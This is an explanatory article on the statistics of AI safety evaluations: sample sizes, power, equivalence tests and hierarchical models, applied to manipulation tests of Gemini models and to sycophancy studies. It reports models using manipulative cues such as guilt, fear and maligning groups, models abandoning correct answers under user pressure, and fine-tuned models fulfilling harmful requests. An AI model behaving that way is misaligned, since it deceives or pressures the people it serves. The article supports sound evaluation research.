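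More revealing tests can substitute for larger ones. Suppose a skilled tester could get a dangerous model to misbehave in 90% of attempts and a safe one in 10%. A single attempt that produced no misbehavior would then be nine times as likely with the safe model, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires a reference model known to misbehave. Developers of manipulation tests could train such a model and use it to find scenarios that clearly distinguish it from a well-behaved one.

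All of these figures assume independent trials. A model that manipulates in 5% of cases would show no manipulation across 120 unrelated items only 0.2% of the time. If the items were instead 30 scenarios in four wordings each, and the wordings of a scenario always gave the same result, it would show none 21% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the manipulation rate after a test with no manipulation would then be 9.5% instead of 2.5%. Real wordings fall somewhere between these two cases.

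A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last response, has likewise run one trial. Kaur warns that counting the messages as a hundred trials is the easiest way to overstate a result. Published counts can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt. The count puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%, but it isn't enough to calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

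### Significant results from small tests exaggerate

With the developer's 30 scenarios and a standard error of 5.2 points, a gap must reach 10.2 points to be significant. If the true rise is 5 points, every significant result will be at least twice too large or in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. They measure them by imagining many repeats of the same study with a known true effect and looking only at the significant results. Their method gives these values for the developer's test:

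| True rise | Power | Average size of significant gaps | Exaggeration | Significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 12.4 points | 6.2 times | 14% |
| 5 points | 16% | 12.9 points | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 7.5 points | 30% | 13.5 points | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 14.6 points | 80% | 16.4 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

Statistically significant gaps on this test average between 12 and 14 points whether the true rise is 2 points or 7.5, so a developer that sees a significant 13-point rise has little idea how large the true rise is. Exaggerated estimates become a problem when power is below about 50%, and estimates in the wrong direction when it is below about 10%.

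Even with a large sample, a significant result can be misleading if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin reanalysed a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for the others. The gap was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant estimate from such a study would be about 25 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

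These calculations need a realistic guess at the true effect, based on evidence from outside the study. This guess is separate from the smallest change that matters. For example, a developer may need to detect a 5-point rise in the manipulation rate, even if similar model updates have typically moved it by only 1 or 2 points. The developer should use the 5 points to choose the sample size, and the 1 or 2 points to judge how far to trust a significant result.

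Lakens (2025), a psychologist who writes about research methods, points out that Gelman himself has described the calculation's value as mainly rhetorical and said he would not use it in practice. For the developer, it is mainly useful for arguing for a larger test. Once the results are in, an interval from −3.2 to +18.2 already shows that the test can't measure the size of the change precisely.

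### Power calculated after the test

When a test finds no significant change, researchers sometimes calculate its power as if the observed gap were the true one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that, for any given test, this "observed power" depends only on the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%. The developer's gap and standard error give a p-value of 0.15, which corresponds to about 30%. The developer could correctly report that its test had low power, so the rise could still be real, but the calculation adds nothing to the p-value.

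Observed power can also mislead readers about non-significant results. Among these results, those with higher observed power have lower p-values, so they are stronger evidence that something changed. Some researchers wrongly argue that high observed power makes a non-significant result good evidence that nothing changed.

Calculating the power for some other effect size after the test has a similar flaw. Suppose the developer had observed a 10-point rise with the same standard error of 5.2 points. The result would just miss significance, and the 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 20.2 points, so the data wouldn't rule out a true rise of 20 points. But the test would have had 97% power to detect a rise of 20 points, which could lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the true rise is smaller than that.

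The interval already uses the observed gap and its standard error, and it shows which changes remain plausible. To claim that the rate has barely changed, a developer needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand.

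## Comparing models in experiments with people

The developer's 120 items measure how often each model tries to manipulate. Finding out whether the attempts would work on people takes an efficacy test. The earlier formulas still apply, with people in place of items. Detecting a change is difficult because people differ from one another far more than two generations of a model are likely to.

### What happens to a participant

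Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models are a good example of the design. Participants sign up through a website for paid research and rate their opinion on a topic, such as a government policy, from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each participant to one of several groups, called arms. In one arm, participants discuss the topic with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. In the baseline arm, they read flashcards that argue for one side instead of using AI. Everyone then rates their opinion again and gets a chance to act on it by signing a petition or donating part of their payment.

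Random assignment makes the groups alike except by chance, so a difference too large for chance must come from what the participants saw. People may change their answers after reading any one-sided case, so one group reads flashcards instead of talking with the model. Comparing the two groups shows what the conversation adds.

Dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment. A pushy model may annoy sceptical participants into leaving, and it will then look more persuasive than it is because the people who stay are easier to persuade. Researchers should therefore ask everyone they assigned for a final answer, including people who abandoned the conversation, and analyse them in their original groups.

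Google DeepMind reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose 30% of the flashcard readers sign a petition, so their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If 45% of the people who talked to the model sign, their odds are 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. Then

odds ratio = 0.82 / 0.43 = 1.9

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A rise from 30% to 45% gives an odds ratio of 1.9, but people were only 1.5 times as likely to sign, not 1.9 times as readers often assume. An odds ratio of 3.6 can describe a rise from 5% to 16% or from 30% to 61%, so readers also need the baseline rate to tell how many people the model influenced.

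### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes safety tests of a new model, including a comparison with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 were in the "adversarial" condition, in which the model was instructed to persuade the participant of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards.

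A separate propensity test counted manipulative cues, meaning visible uses of a manipulative technique, in simulated dialogues and in the transcripts of the human experiment. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro produced these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help the user reach a decision.

The efficacy test found no such rise. Both models beat the flashcards by a statistically significant margin on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not significant. The company wrote that it had seen no evidence that the extra cues made the newer model more effective, and that the results were not near its alert thresholds.

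How much that null result means depends on how many people talked to each model, which the report doesn't make clear. It gives the 421 and the 189 as the numbers "for each model", but they add up to all 610 participants. The 421 people may have been divided between the two models, with about 210 for each. Or each model may have had 421 people, which would put Gemini 2.5 Pro's participants outside the 610. The company also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, so some groups could have been smaller than 210.

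The table shows what each arrangement could detect, assuming that 30% of the people who talked to the older model changed their minds or acted as it wanted. The last column gives the chance of a significant result if the newer model's true rate were 35%.

| People per model | Minimum detectable difference | Same difference as an odds ratio | Chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
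| 421 | 8.8 points | 1.5 | 34% |
| 210 | 12.5 points | 1.7 | 20% |
| 105 | 17.7 points | 2.1 | 12% |

With 210 people per model, the minimum detectable difference would be about 8 percentage points if the older model's rate were 10%, and nearly 14 if it were 50%.

The bottom row is there because of how the company scores beliefs. According to the fuller account of the method that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026, each person counts towards only one of two belief measures. Someone who starts on the side the model is arguing against counts towards "flip in belief", which records whether they crossed the midpoint of 50. Someone who starts neutral or on the model's side counts towards "strengthening of belief". The split is fair because it depends only on the person's first answer and the assigned position, but it roughly halves the sample for each measure.

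So if the newer model had won over five more people in every hundred than the older one, this experiment would probably have missed the difference. The company's main conclusion is about whether the model is dangerous enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. That conclusion is better supported, because a test can show that a model is far below such a level even if it can't rank the model against its predecessor. A claim that Gemini 3 Pro is no more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro would need an equivalence test.

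The experiment also can't show whether the extra cues matter. In the company's later policy experiments, more than tripling the share of responses with cues made no significant difference to participants. The rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro may well have been smaller, and any effect would have been hard to detect with a few hundred participants.

### Beating the baseline says little about the gap

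Readers often compare two models by checking which of them beat the flashcards. Suppose the developer from the invented case runs its own experiment, with 200 people in each arm. Sixty of the flashcard readers sign the petition (30%), compared with 78 of the people who talked to the older model (39%) and 82 of those who talked to the newer one (41%).

The newer model beats the flashcards significantly (p = 0.02) and the older one does not (p = 0.06), but these results are not evidence that the newer model is more effective. The two models are 2 points apart, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from −7.6 to +11.6 points.

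Two models can also both differ significantly from the control when there is a substantial rise from one to the other. If 45% of people had signed after talking to the older model and 54% after talking to the newer one, both models would have easily beaten the flashcards, but the 9-point gap between them would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.07).

In both cases the developer needs to test the newer model directly against the older one. When the two models share a baseline arm, the flashcard readers' results cancel out of that comparison. If chance put unusually stubborn people in the baseline arm, both models look more persuasive than they are by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same.

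This also makes charts of odds ratios misleading, because the interval around each model's odds ratio includes chance variation in the baseline arm, which both models share. Suppose 210 people talked to each of two models and 45% of each group signed, compared with 30% of the 189 flashcard readers in the baseline arm. Combining the two published intervals as if they were independent would make the margin of error for the comparison between the models about 1.5 times too wide.

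The situation is worse when the models come from separate experiments, each with its own baseline arm. The developer then has to compare one gap with another:

difference = (newer model − its flashcards) − (older model − its flashcards)

Subtracting each experiment's baseline means that four arms contribute noise instead of two. With arms of equal size and similar rates, the variance doubles and the minimum detectable difference grows by 41%, from 12.5 points to 17.7 with 210 people per arm. The subtraction also assumes that the flashcards worked equally well both times. That could fail if the company edited the cards, recruited in a different country or ran the second experiment after a news story had changed people's minds. Subtracting the baselines is still better than comparing raw rates across experiments, but running the old model again alongside the new one is better than either.

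A developer that only wants to compare the two models could drop the flashcard baseline. With 610 people and a 30% rate, two arms of 305 can detect a difference of 10.4 points, while three arms of about 203 can detect one of 12.7. The third arm is usually worth this modest loss of sensitivity, because without a baseline the developer couldn't tell whether either model had any effect.

### The same odds ratio twice

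Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in a single sentence. On measures of belief change, the new model's highest odds ratio against the non-AI baseline was 3.6, "the same as Gemini 3 Pro", and it did not reach the alert threshold. The company tested the model in Deep Think mode. The card does not give a sample size or interval for this result, or state whether the two models shared a baseline arm.

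Identical results from two models are weak evidence that nothing changed if the experiment is small. Suppose the odds ratio of 3.6 came from 105 people who talked to the model and 95 who read flashcards, roughly what one belief measure would have had in an experiment of the earlier size. If 30% of the flashcard readers changed their beliefs, the rate among people who talked to the model would be 61%, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from about 2.0 to 6.5. If 61% of 105 people who talked to a second model also changed their beliefs, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates would still run from −13 to +13 percentage points.

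The number is also a maximum, and the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If an evaluation produced six odds ratios of this precision and the true value of each was 2.5, the largest would typically be about 3.7. The maximum can also come from a different measure for each model, so two models with equal maxima may not have scored alike on any one measure. Reporting an interval for the gap between models on every measure would be much more informative.

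Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) reports no new experiment on manipulation. The company judged that this model had no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro and relied on the earlier results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers harmful manipulation in about 15 pages, compared with roughly three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. A comparison between models depends on how many people talked to each one, whether the older model ran in the same experiment, and the interval for the difference between their results.

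### Ten thousand people and one model

The March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues was far larger, with 10,101 participants in nine experiments. It tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show whether one model is more manipulative than another. But its results varied considerably with the subject, the country and the baseline, so a comparison between models has to keep all three the same.

The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. Each experiment had three arms of about equal size. In one arm, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use specific manipulative cues. In another, it had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. People in the third arm read flashcards. People who talked to the model had to exchange at least five messages with it each way.

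In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a civic organisation, which the researchers later revealed was fictitious. The petition matched each participant's final opinion, so anyone who ended up disagreeing with the model could not sign for its side. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up bonus money for a trial supply.

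The researchers pooled the three countries and tested whether the arms differed on each measure, with a correction for the number of tests.

| Subject | Model against flashcards | Explicit instructions to manipulate against none |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Model more effective on both belief measures and the petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Model more effective on both belief measures and the bonus stake | More effective at strengthening beliefs |
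| Health | More effective at flipping beliefs, but only with explicit instructions; less effective at strengthening them without such instructions | More effective at flipping beliefs |

Each arm had about 1,120 people per subject. At a 30% base rate, the minimum detectable difference is 5.4 points on the petition and about 7.7 on each belief measure. So even with ten thousand participants, the lack of a significant difference between the two policy arms does not rule out an effect of several points.

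The health flashcards were unusually persuasive. The researchers had presented them as reviews from focus groups, while the finance cards quoted analysts and the policy cards summarised search results. The model may have looked weak in health partly because it was compared with more persuasive flashcards. A developer that rewrote its flashcards between two generations could create or erase a rise in the odds ratio without any change in the model.

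Countries differed on all 12 combinations of subject and measure. In follow-up comparisons, India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 cases, while 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. These tests pooled all three arms, including the flashcard readers, so they show that people in different countries change their answers at different rates, but not that the AI affects them differently. Either way, comparing an older model tested in one country with a newer one tested in another couldn't separate a change in the model from a difference between the countries.

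Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were associated with changes in belief or behaviour. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings.

These correlations are weak evidence for two reasons. First, the researchers say they did not correct for multiple tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, although the researchers left out cues with 150 observations or fewer. If no cue had any effect and the tests were independent, 32 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 81% of the time. Second, and more importantly, nobody assigned the cues at random. A model may use guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would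 make guilt look counterproductive even if it had no effect. To find out whether guilt works, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to a model that uses it or one that doesn't.

### How many people a comparison needs

Yes-or-no outcomes require many participants. To have 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in petition signing, a developer needs about 1,370 people per model. The 0–100 belief scale can require fewer because it records how far each person moved. On the company's belief measures, a move from 45 to 55 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 45 does not. If beliefs follow a bell curve, splitting them into yes or no at the middle increases the number of people needed to detect the same small shift by about 57%.

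For the average on such a scale, the number of people needed for each model is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is again the smallest difference worth detecting, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the SD would be about 29, so 25 is a plausible value for a topic on which people disagree. Before averaging, the developer should reverse the scale for participants who talked to a model arguing *against* a policy, so that a higher number always means an answer closer to the model's position.

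With an SD of 25, detecting a 5-point gap between two models takes about 390 people per model. A 3-point gap takes about 1,090 per model, and a 1-point gap about 9,800. Comparing two models on one question would then take almost 20,000 people, more than in all nine of the March experiments combined.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of which row of that calculation applies. It reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Detecting a gap of that size would take roughly 3,800 people per model. How developers refined and instructed a model mattered more than its scale, so two generations could differ by more than 1.6 points. Still, a developer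 that designs a test to detect a 5-point gap may be looking for a difference that rarely occurs.

### Adjusting for what people believed beforehand

Much of the variation in participants' final answers existed before the experiment started. Someone who strongly supported a policy at the start will probably still support it ten minutes later, whichever model they talked to. If researchers recorded participants' initial answers, they can remove most of this variation.

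A simple way is to compare changes, by subtracting each person's first answer from their second. A better way is a regression, which estimates the gap between models among people with the same starting belief:

final belief = *a* + *b* × prior belief + *c* × (1 for the newer model, 0 for the older)

The number *c* is the adjusted gap. Suppose the people who talked to the newer model happened to start at 52 on average and finished at 60, and those who talked to the older one started at 49 and finished at 55. The raw gap in final beliefs is 5 points, but the newer model's group started 3 points higher. If *b* is 0.8, that starting difference predicts a 2.4-point gap at the end, so the adjusted gap is 2.6 points.

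If *ρ* is the correlation between first and second answers, adjusting for first answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − *ρ*². Comparing changes multiplies it by 2 × (1 − *ρ*), assuming the answers are equally spread out each time. The table gives the number of people per model needed to detect a 3-point gap when final answers have an SD of 25.

| Correlation between first and second answers | Final beliefs only | Changes | Adjusted for prior belief |
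|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,090 | 1,530 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 820 |
| 0.7 | 1,090 | 650 | 560 |
| 0.8 | 1,090 | 440 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 1,090 | 220 | 210 |

When the correlation between people's first and final answers is below 0.5, comparing changes adds more noise than it removes, so it is worse than ignoring the first answer. A regression that adjusts for the first answer is never worse than ignoring it, apart from a negligible loss in very small samples. At a correlation of 0.8, the regression cuts the number of people needed to detect a 1-point gap from about 9,800 to 3,500.

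The saving depends on what the SD of 25 describes. If a pilot shows that people's *changes* have an SD of 25, comparing changes still takes the full 1,090 people, because the 25 already reflects the subtraction. The developer should get both the SD and the correlation from a pilot.

People who are asked for their belief before the conversation may remember answering 60 and stay near 60 afterward to seem consistent. This would raise the correlation between the two answers but also shrink the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Putting a few unrelated questions between the first answer and the conversation may help.

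Researchers can adjust for anything they measured before the conversation, such as age or trust in AI, though a participant's earlier answer to the same question usually helps most. They should not adjust for anything measured afterwards. For instance, a manipulative model may work partly by getting participants to like it, so adjusting for how much they liked it could remove part of the effect.

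### Topics are a sample too

The policy experiments in the March study used three policies per country and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. A model may argue better about some policies than others, and the gap between two models may also vary by policy. A developer who wants to know about political topics in general therefore has a sample of only three policies, however many people discuss them. The policies act as clusters, like the scenarios in a prompt test.

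Suppose the true gap between the newer and older models varies across topics with an SD of 4 points. The standard error of the average gap is then

standard error = √( 2 × SD² / *n* + 4² / number of topics )

With 1,090 people per model and no adjustment for prior belief, the minimum detectable difference depends on the number of topics like this:

| Topics | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
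| 3 | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points |

An experiment that should detect a 3-point gap between models can detect only a 7-point gap if it uses three topics, and recruiting more people can lower that to 6.5 points at best. Both figures are optimistic because they use a multiplier of 1.96 for a 5% test. The correct multiplier with three topics is 4.3, so an observed gap would have to reach about 11 points to be significant.

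This noise is easy to reduce, because an experiment can give each participant a different topic without recruiting more people. Each topic needs only a clear statement to agree or disagree with, plus a set of flashcards if the experiment has a baseline arm. With the 707 issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the same variation between topics would add a standard error of only 0.15 points. Both models should get the same topics in the same proportions, so that an easy topic doesn't favour either one.

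As with a fixed list of prompts, variation between topics does not add to the uncertainty if the developer cares only about those three policies, perhaps because they are on next month's ballot. In the March health experiments, participants chose their own topic from sleep, digestion and inflammation. This makes the conversations more realistic, but the results apply to people discussing a problem they chose.

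### Each conversation happens once

The model also says something different to each participant. Researchers can't average out this variation with repeated runs, because they can't persuade the same person afresh each time. They don't need to account for it separately, because each participant has only one conversation, so the variation is already part of the spread in the final answers. Only recruiting more people reduces its effect on the result.

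Flashcards are different because everyone assigned to the same policy and side reads the same six cards. If those cards happen to be weak, recruiting more readers won't average that out. Randomly assigning readers to several sets of cards would show how much the choice of cards affects the baseline.

A study needs fewer people if each participant talks to both models, about different topics and in random order, because each person then serves as their own comparison. If participants' two final answers have a correlation of 0.3, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 760 people in total instead of 2,180. The risk is that the first conversation affects the second. Someone who has just caught one model inventing a deadline will be harder to fool a few minutes later. If the newer model is the more blatant of the two, the older one will look less effective than it is whenever it goes second. Analysing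 only the first conversations avoids this problem, but the study then needs the larger sample again.

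## Decide whether several model generations show a trend

Comparing two models can show that one manipulates more than the other. Developers and outside researchers often want to make a broader claim, such as that manipulation is rising from one generation to the next. That claim is about a sequence of models, so each model counts as one data point. A developer that sends 10,000 prompts to each of four generations measures each model's score very precisely but still has only four data points for judging the trend.

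### How often chance puts models in order

If there is no trend and each generation's true rate varies a little around the same average, any order of the scores is as likely as any other. Three scores can come in six orders, so three generations rise steadily one time in six. Four generations rise steadily one time in 24, and the newest of five has the highest score one time in five. These chances double if a change in the opposite direction would have been just as striking. For example, the newest of five has either the highest or the lowest score two times in five.

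Adding more prompts doesn't change these odds. The order of the models is decided by luck in the prompts and responses when the test is noisy, and by small accidental differences between the models when it is very precise. A steady rise over three generations is therefore weak evidence of a trend, however large the test was.

### Six models and 4,800 judgments

In a recent study of sycophancy, the same data support a firm conclusion about an average but almost none about differences between models. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. "Agentic scaffolding" here means the extra turns of feedback a model gets when it works through a task step by step. In the four conditions, the model answered once, was asked to reconsider, was contradicted by the user,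 or listed reasons for and against before deciding.

When the user contradicted them, all six models called more reviews genuine. Jittham gives the average rise as 12.8 percentage points, but the six rises in the paper's breakdown average 11.2. They range from 4 to 15 points, and five are significant. The tests on individual models had a power of only 0.42 to 0.80, so the one non-significant result, for GPT-4.1, doesn't show that the model was unaffected. GPT-4.1 also had little room to rise, because it called 92.5% of reviews genuine at the start.

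Jittham's pooled test treats the 1,200 judgments in each condition as independent. A stricter analysis treats each of the six rises as one data point and gives a 95% interval of 7.1 to 15.2 points for the average rise. The conclusion still holds because contradiction shifted every model in the same direction by fairly similar amounts.

Jittham also checked whether models that called more reviews genuine at the start were less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation across the six models was −0.16, with an interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The 4,800 judgments hardly narrow the interval, because the correlation has only six data points, one per model. A correlation between manipulation and release date across so few models would have the same problem.

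Jittham calls the result inconclusive and recommends testing at least 15 to 20 models. Even 20 would give 80% power only for correlations of about 0.6 or stronger, and Jittham calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29. Jittham still claims in the abstract that more capable models show larger rises, but the three reasoning models rose by 11.3 points on average and the other three by 11.0.

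### How much versions of one model differ

To judge whether a 5-point change between generations is unusual, a developer needs to know how much scores vary between versions by chance. The cleanest evidence comes from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. (Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.) They spent weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. Then they ran one recipe three times, changing only the random seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Every difference they had interpreted was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about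 11 training runs per recipe, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 2 to 28 points.

Safety scores can also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, using five seeds for each setup, and sent every resulting model 440 harmful requests. In the setup with the widest gap, the model fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. Chance variation in the responses alone would typically spread five such scores over less than 5 points, so the seed probably mattered, though with many setups, some are more likely to show a wide gap by chance.

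Other training methods give steadier results. *DACE* (2026) trained a small model to resist harmful requests, using two methods with three seeds each. On two sets of adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.75 points. The two methods differed by several times that, 2.4 points on one set and 2.9 on the other.

These experiments measured accuracy or compliance with harmful requests in fairly small models, and they repeated only the last stages of training, so no single number from them can be used to estimate how much manipulation rates vary between versions of a large commercial model. Released versions probably differ more than training runs with different random seeds do, because developers also change the data and methods.

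*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results can change within one model generation. Researchers led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI built a propensity test that instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of a given statement, and a judge model decides whether each reply attempts it. The statements include 100 that are plainly harmful, such as encouragements to violence. During the project, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it offered to developers, and the rate of attempts on the harmful statements changed clearly each time. In two of the five harmful categories, the attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower for the June 2025 version than for earlier ones. The researchers had by then reported their results to Google, so at least part of the drop was probably deliberate. All three versions were called Gemini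 2.5 Pro, so a chart with one point per generation would have shown only the version the evaluator happened to test.

### Fit a line through five generations

Suppose the developer now has five generations, released six months apart, and has written 600 unrelated scenarios. Each generation responds to every scenario once.

| Generation | Years since the first | Manipulation rate | Standard error |
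|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17% | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 1 | 13% | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 1.5 | 16% | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 2 | 21% | 1.7 points |

A regression on release date fits the line that comes closest to the scores:

manipulation rate = *a* + *b* × years since the first release

The slope, *b*, is the average change per year. A weighted regression gives precise scores more influence, usually by weighting each one by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. With these weights, the slope is 3.3 points a year (95% interval 1.5 to 5.1). The p-value is about 0.0005, which looks like very strong evidence of a rise.

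This calculation assumes that every model's true rate lies exactly on the line and that scores differ from it only because of chance in the scenarios and responses. The five scores don't fit that assumption well, since they would scatter this widely around the line only about 2% of the time if it were true.

The remedy is a model-level random effect, which lets each model's true rate differ from the line by its own random amount. This amount covers luck in training as well as any one-off change the developer made to that version. Its standard deviation, *τ*, has to come from the data. In the example, the scores vary around the line with a variance of 7.3, and the standard errors account for about 2.2 of that. The remaining 5.1 is the variance between versions, so *τ* is about 2.3 points. The weights become

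weight = 1 / ( SE² + *τ*² )

The slope barely changes, at 3.4 points a year, but its standard error nearly doubles, from 0.9 to 1.7. The multiplier also grows, from 1.96 to 3.18, because five models minus two estimated numbers, *a* and *b*, leave only three spare data points for measuring the scatter. The interval now runs from −2.1 to +8.8 points a year and the p-value is 0.14, so the same 3,000 responses no longer show whether manipulation is rising.

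Using the same scenarios for all five generations would further narrow the simple regression's interval, because luck in the choice of scenarios partly cancels out. It wouldn't narrow the wider interval, which already reflects the scatter left after that cancelling.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use regression to relate the results of many trials to some feature of those trials. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) recommend allowing for leftover variation between studies in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewing medical trials. They generally advise against such regressions with fewer than ten studies. They also warn that the multiplier of 1.96 makes intervals too narrow when there are few studies, while the larger multiplier can make them too wide when there are only two or three. In the example, 1.96 would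 have given an interval from 0.0 to 6.7, so the trend looks borderline or absent depending only on the multiplier.

With few models, the estimate of *τ* is unreliable. If the true value were 2.3 points, about one in six series like this one would still lie close enough to a line to give an estimate of zero. The developer would then be using the narrow interval again without knowing it. A zero estimate from four or five models is therefore weak evidence that *τ* is zero.

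Adding prompts does little to narrow the margin of error on the slope. Ten times as many scenarios would reduce it only from 5.4 points a year to 4.6. If the developer instead spread the original 3,000 responses over ten models released during the same two years, it would fall to 3.5. The original test of five generations would have 80% power to detect only a rise of about 7 points a year or more, enough to take the rate from 12% to 26% in two years.

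Few developers have ten generations, but many have several versions of each. Those versions share most of their training, so the analysis should treat them as a cluster within their generation. They still help estimate how much scores vary between versions. Repeating the last stage of training with a few random seeds would also help, though it captures only part of the variation.

### Use a hierarchical Bayesian model

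A hierarchical model describes data that come in layers, such as responses within models and models within a series. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for analysing AI tests this way. For the developer's series, the model would have three parts:

- number of manipulative responses ~ binomial( number of responses, *p* )
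- log odds of *p* = *a* + *b* × years since the first release + *u*
- *u* ~ normal( 0, *τ* )

The sign ~ means "varies randomly according to". The first part accounts for chance in the responses, and *u* is each model's own departure from the trend. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps the predicted rate between 0% and 100%, which a straight line fitted to the rate itself can't guarantee. The analysis needs a prior for each unknown quantity and returns a range of plausible values for all of them at once.

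One of the framework's worked examples illustrates the point about data points with coding and reasoning questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, with a tiny margin of error. The pooled score is close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model instead put overall performance midway between the two scores. Its interval was wide enough to span both because the roughly 8,000 answers covered only two subject areas.

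Hierarchical models also partly pool the results, pulling noisy scores towards the overall pattern. In the developer's series, the newest model's rate would move from 21% to about 20.3%, because part of its distance from the line is probably luck.

With five models, the results depend heavily on the prior for *τ*. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the spread between subject areas a prior that makes a standard deviation above 0.2 on the log-odds scale unlikely. Near a 15% manipulation rate, that is about 2.5 percentage points. A developer who copied this prior would assume that versions of a model differ very little. The table compares it with a looser prior that allows a standard deviation up to about 6 points. The Bayesian results use percentage points instead of log odds to keep them comparable.

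| Analysis of the same five scores | Slope, points a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression, no variation between versions | 3.3 | 1.5 to 5.1 |
| Weighted regression with a random effect for each model | 3.4 | −2.1 to 8.8 |
| Bayesian, versions probably differ by under 2.5 points | 3.4 | 0.6 to 6.2 |
| Bayesian, versions probably differ by under 6 points | 3.4 | −0.6 to 7.4 |

The rise is clear only under the tight prior. The data can't settle how much versions vary, and the prior makes the assumption about that variation visible, so this sensitivity isn't a defect of the method. The developer should justify the prior with evidence about earlier versions and report the result under at least one other prior. Given the seed experiments and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the looser prior is easier to defend.

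*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later paper from the HiBayES researchers, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior keeps estimates steady even when the prior is wrong. NIST likewise found that a related type of layered model estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods when it was well specified, though it required more assumptions about the data.

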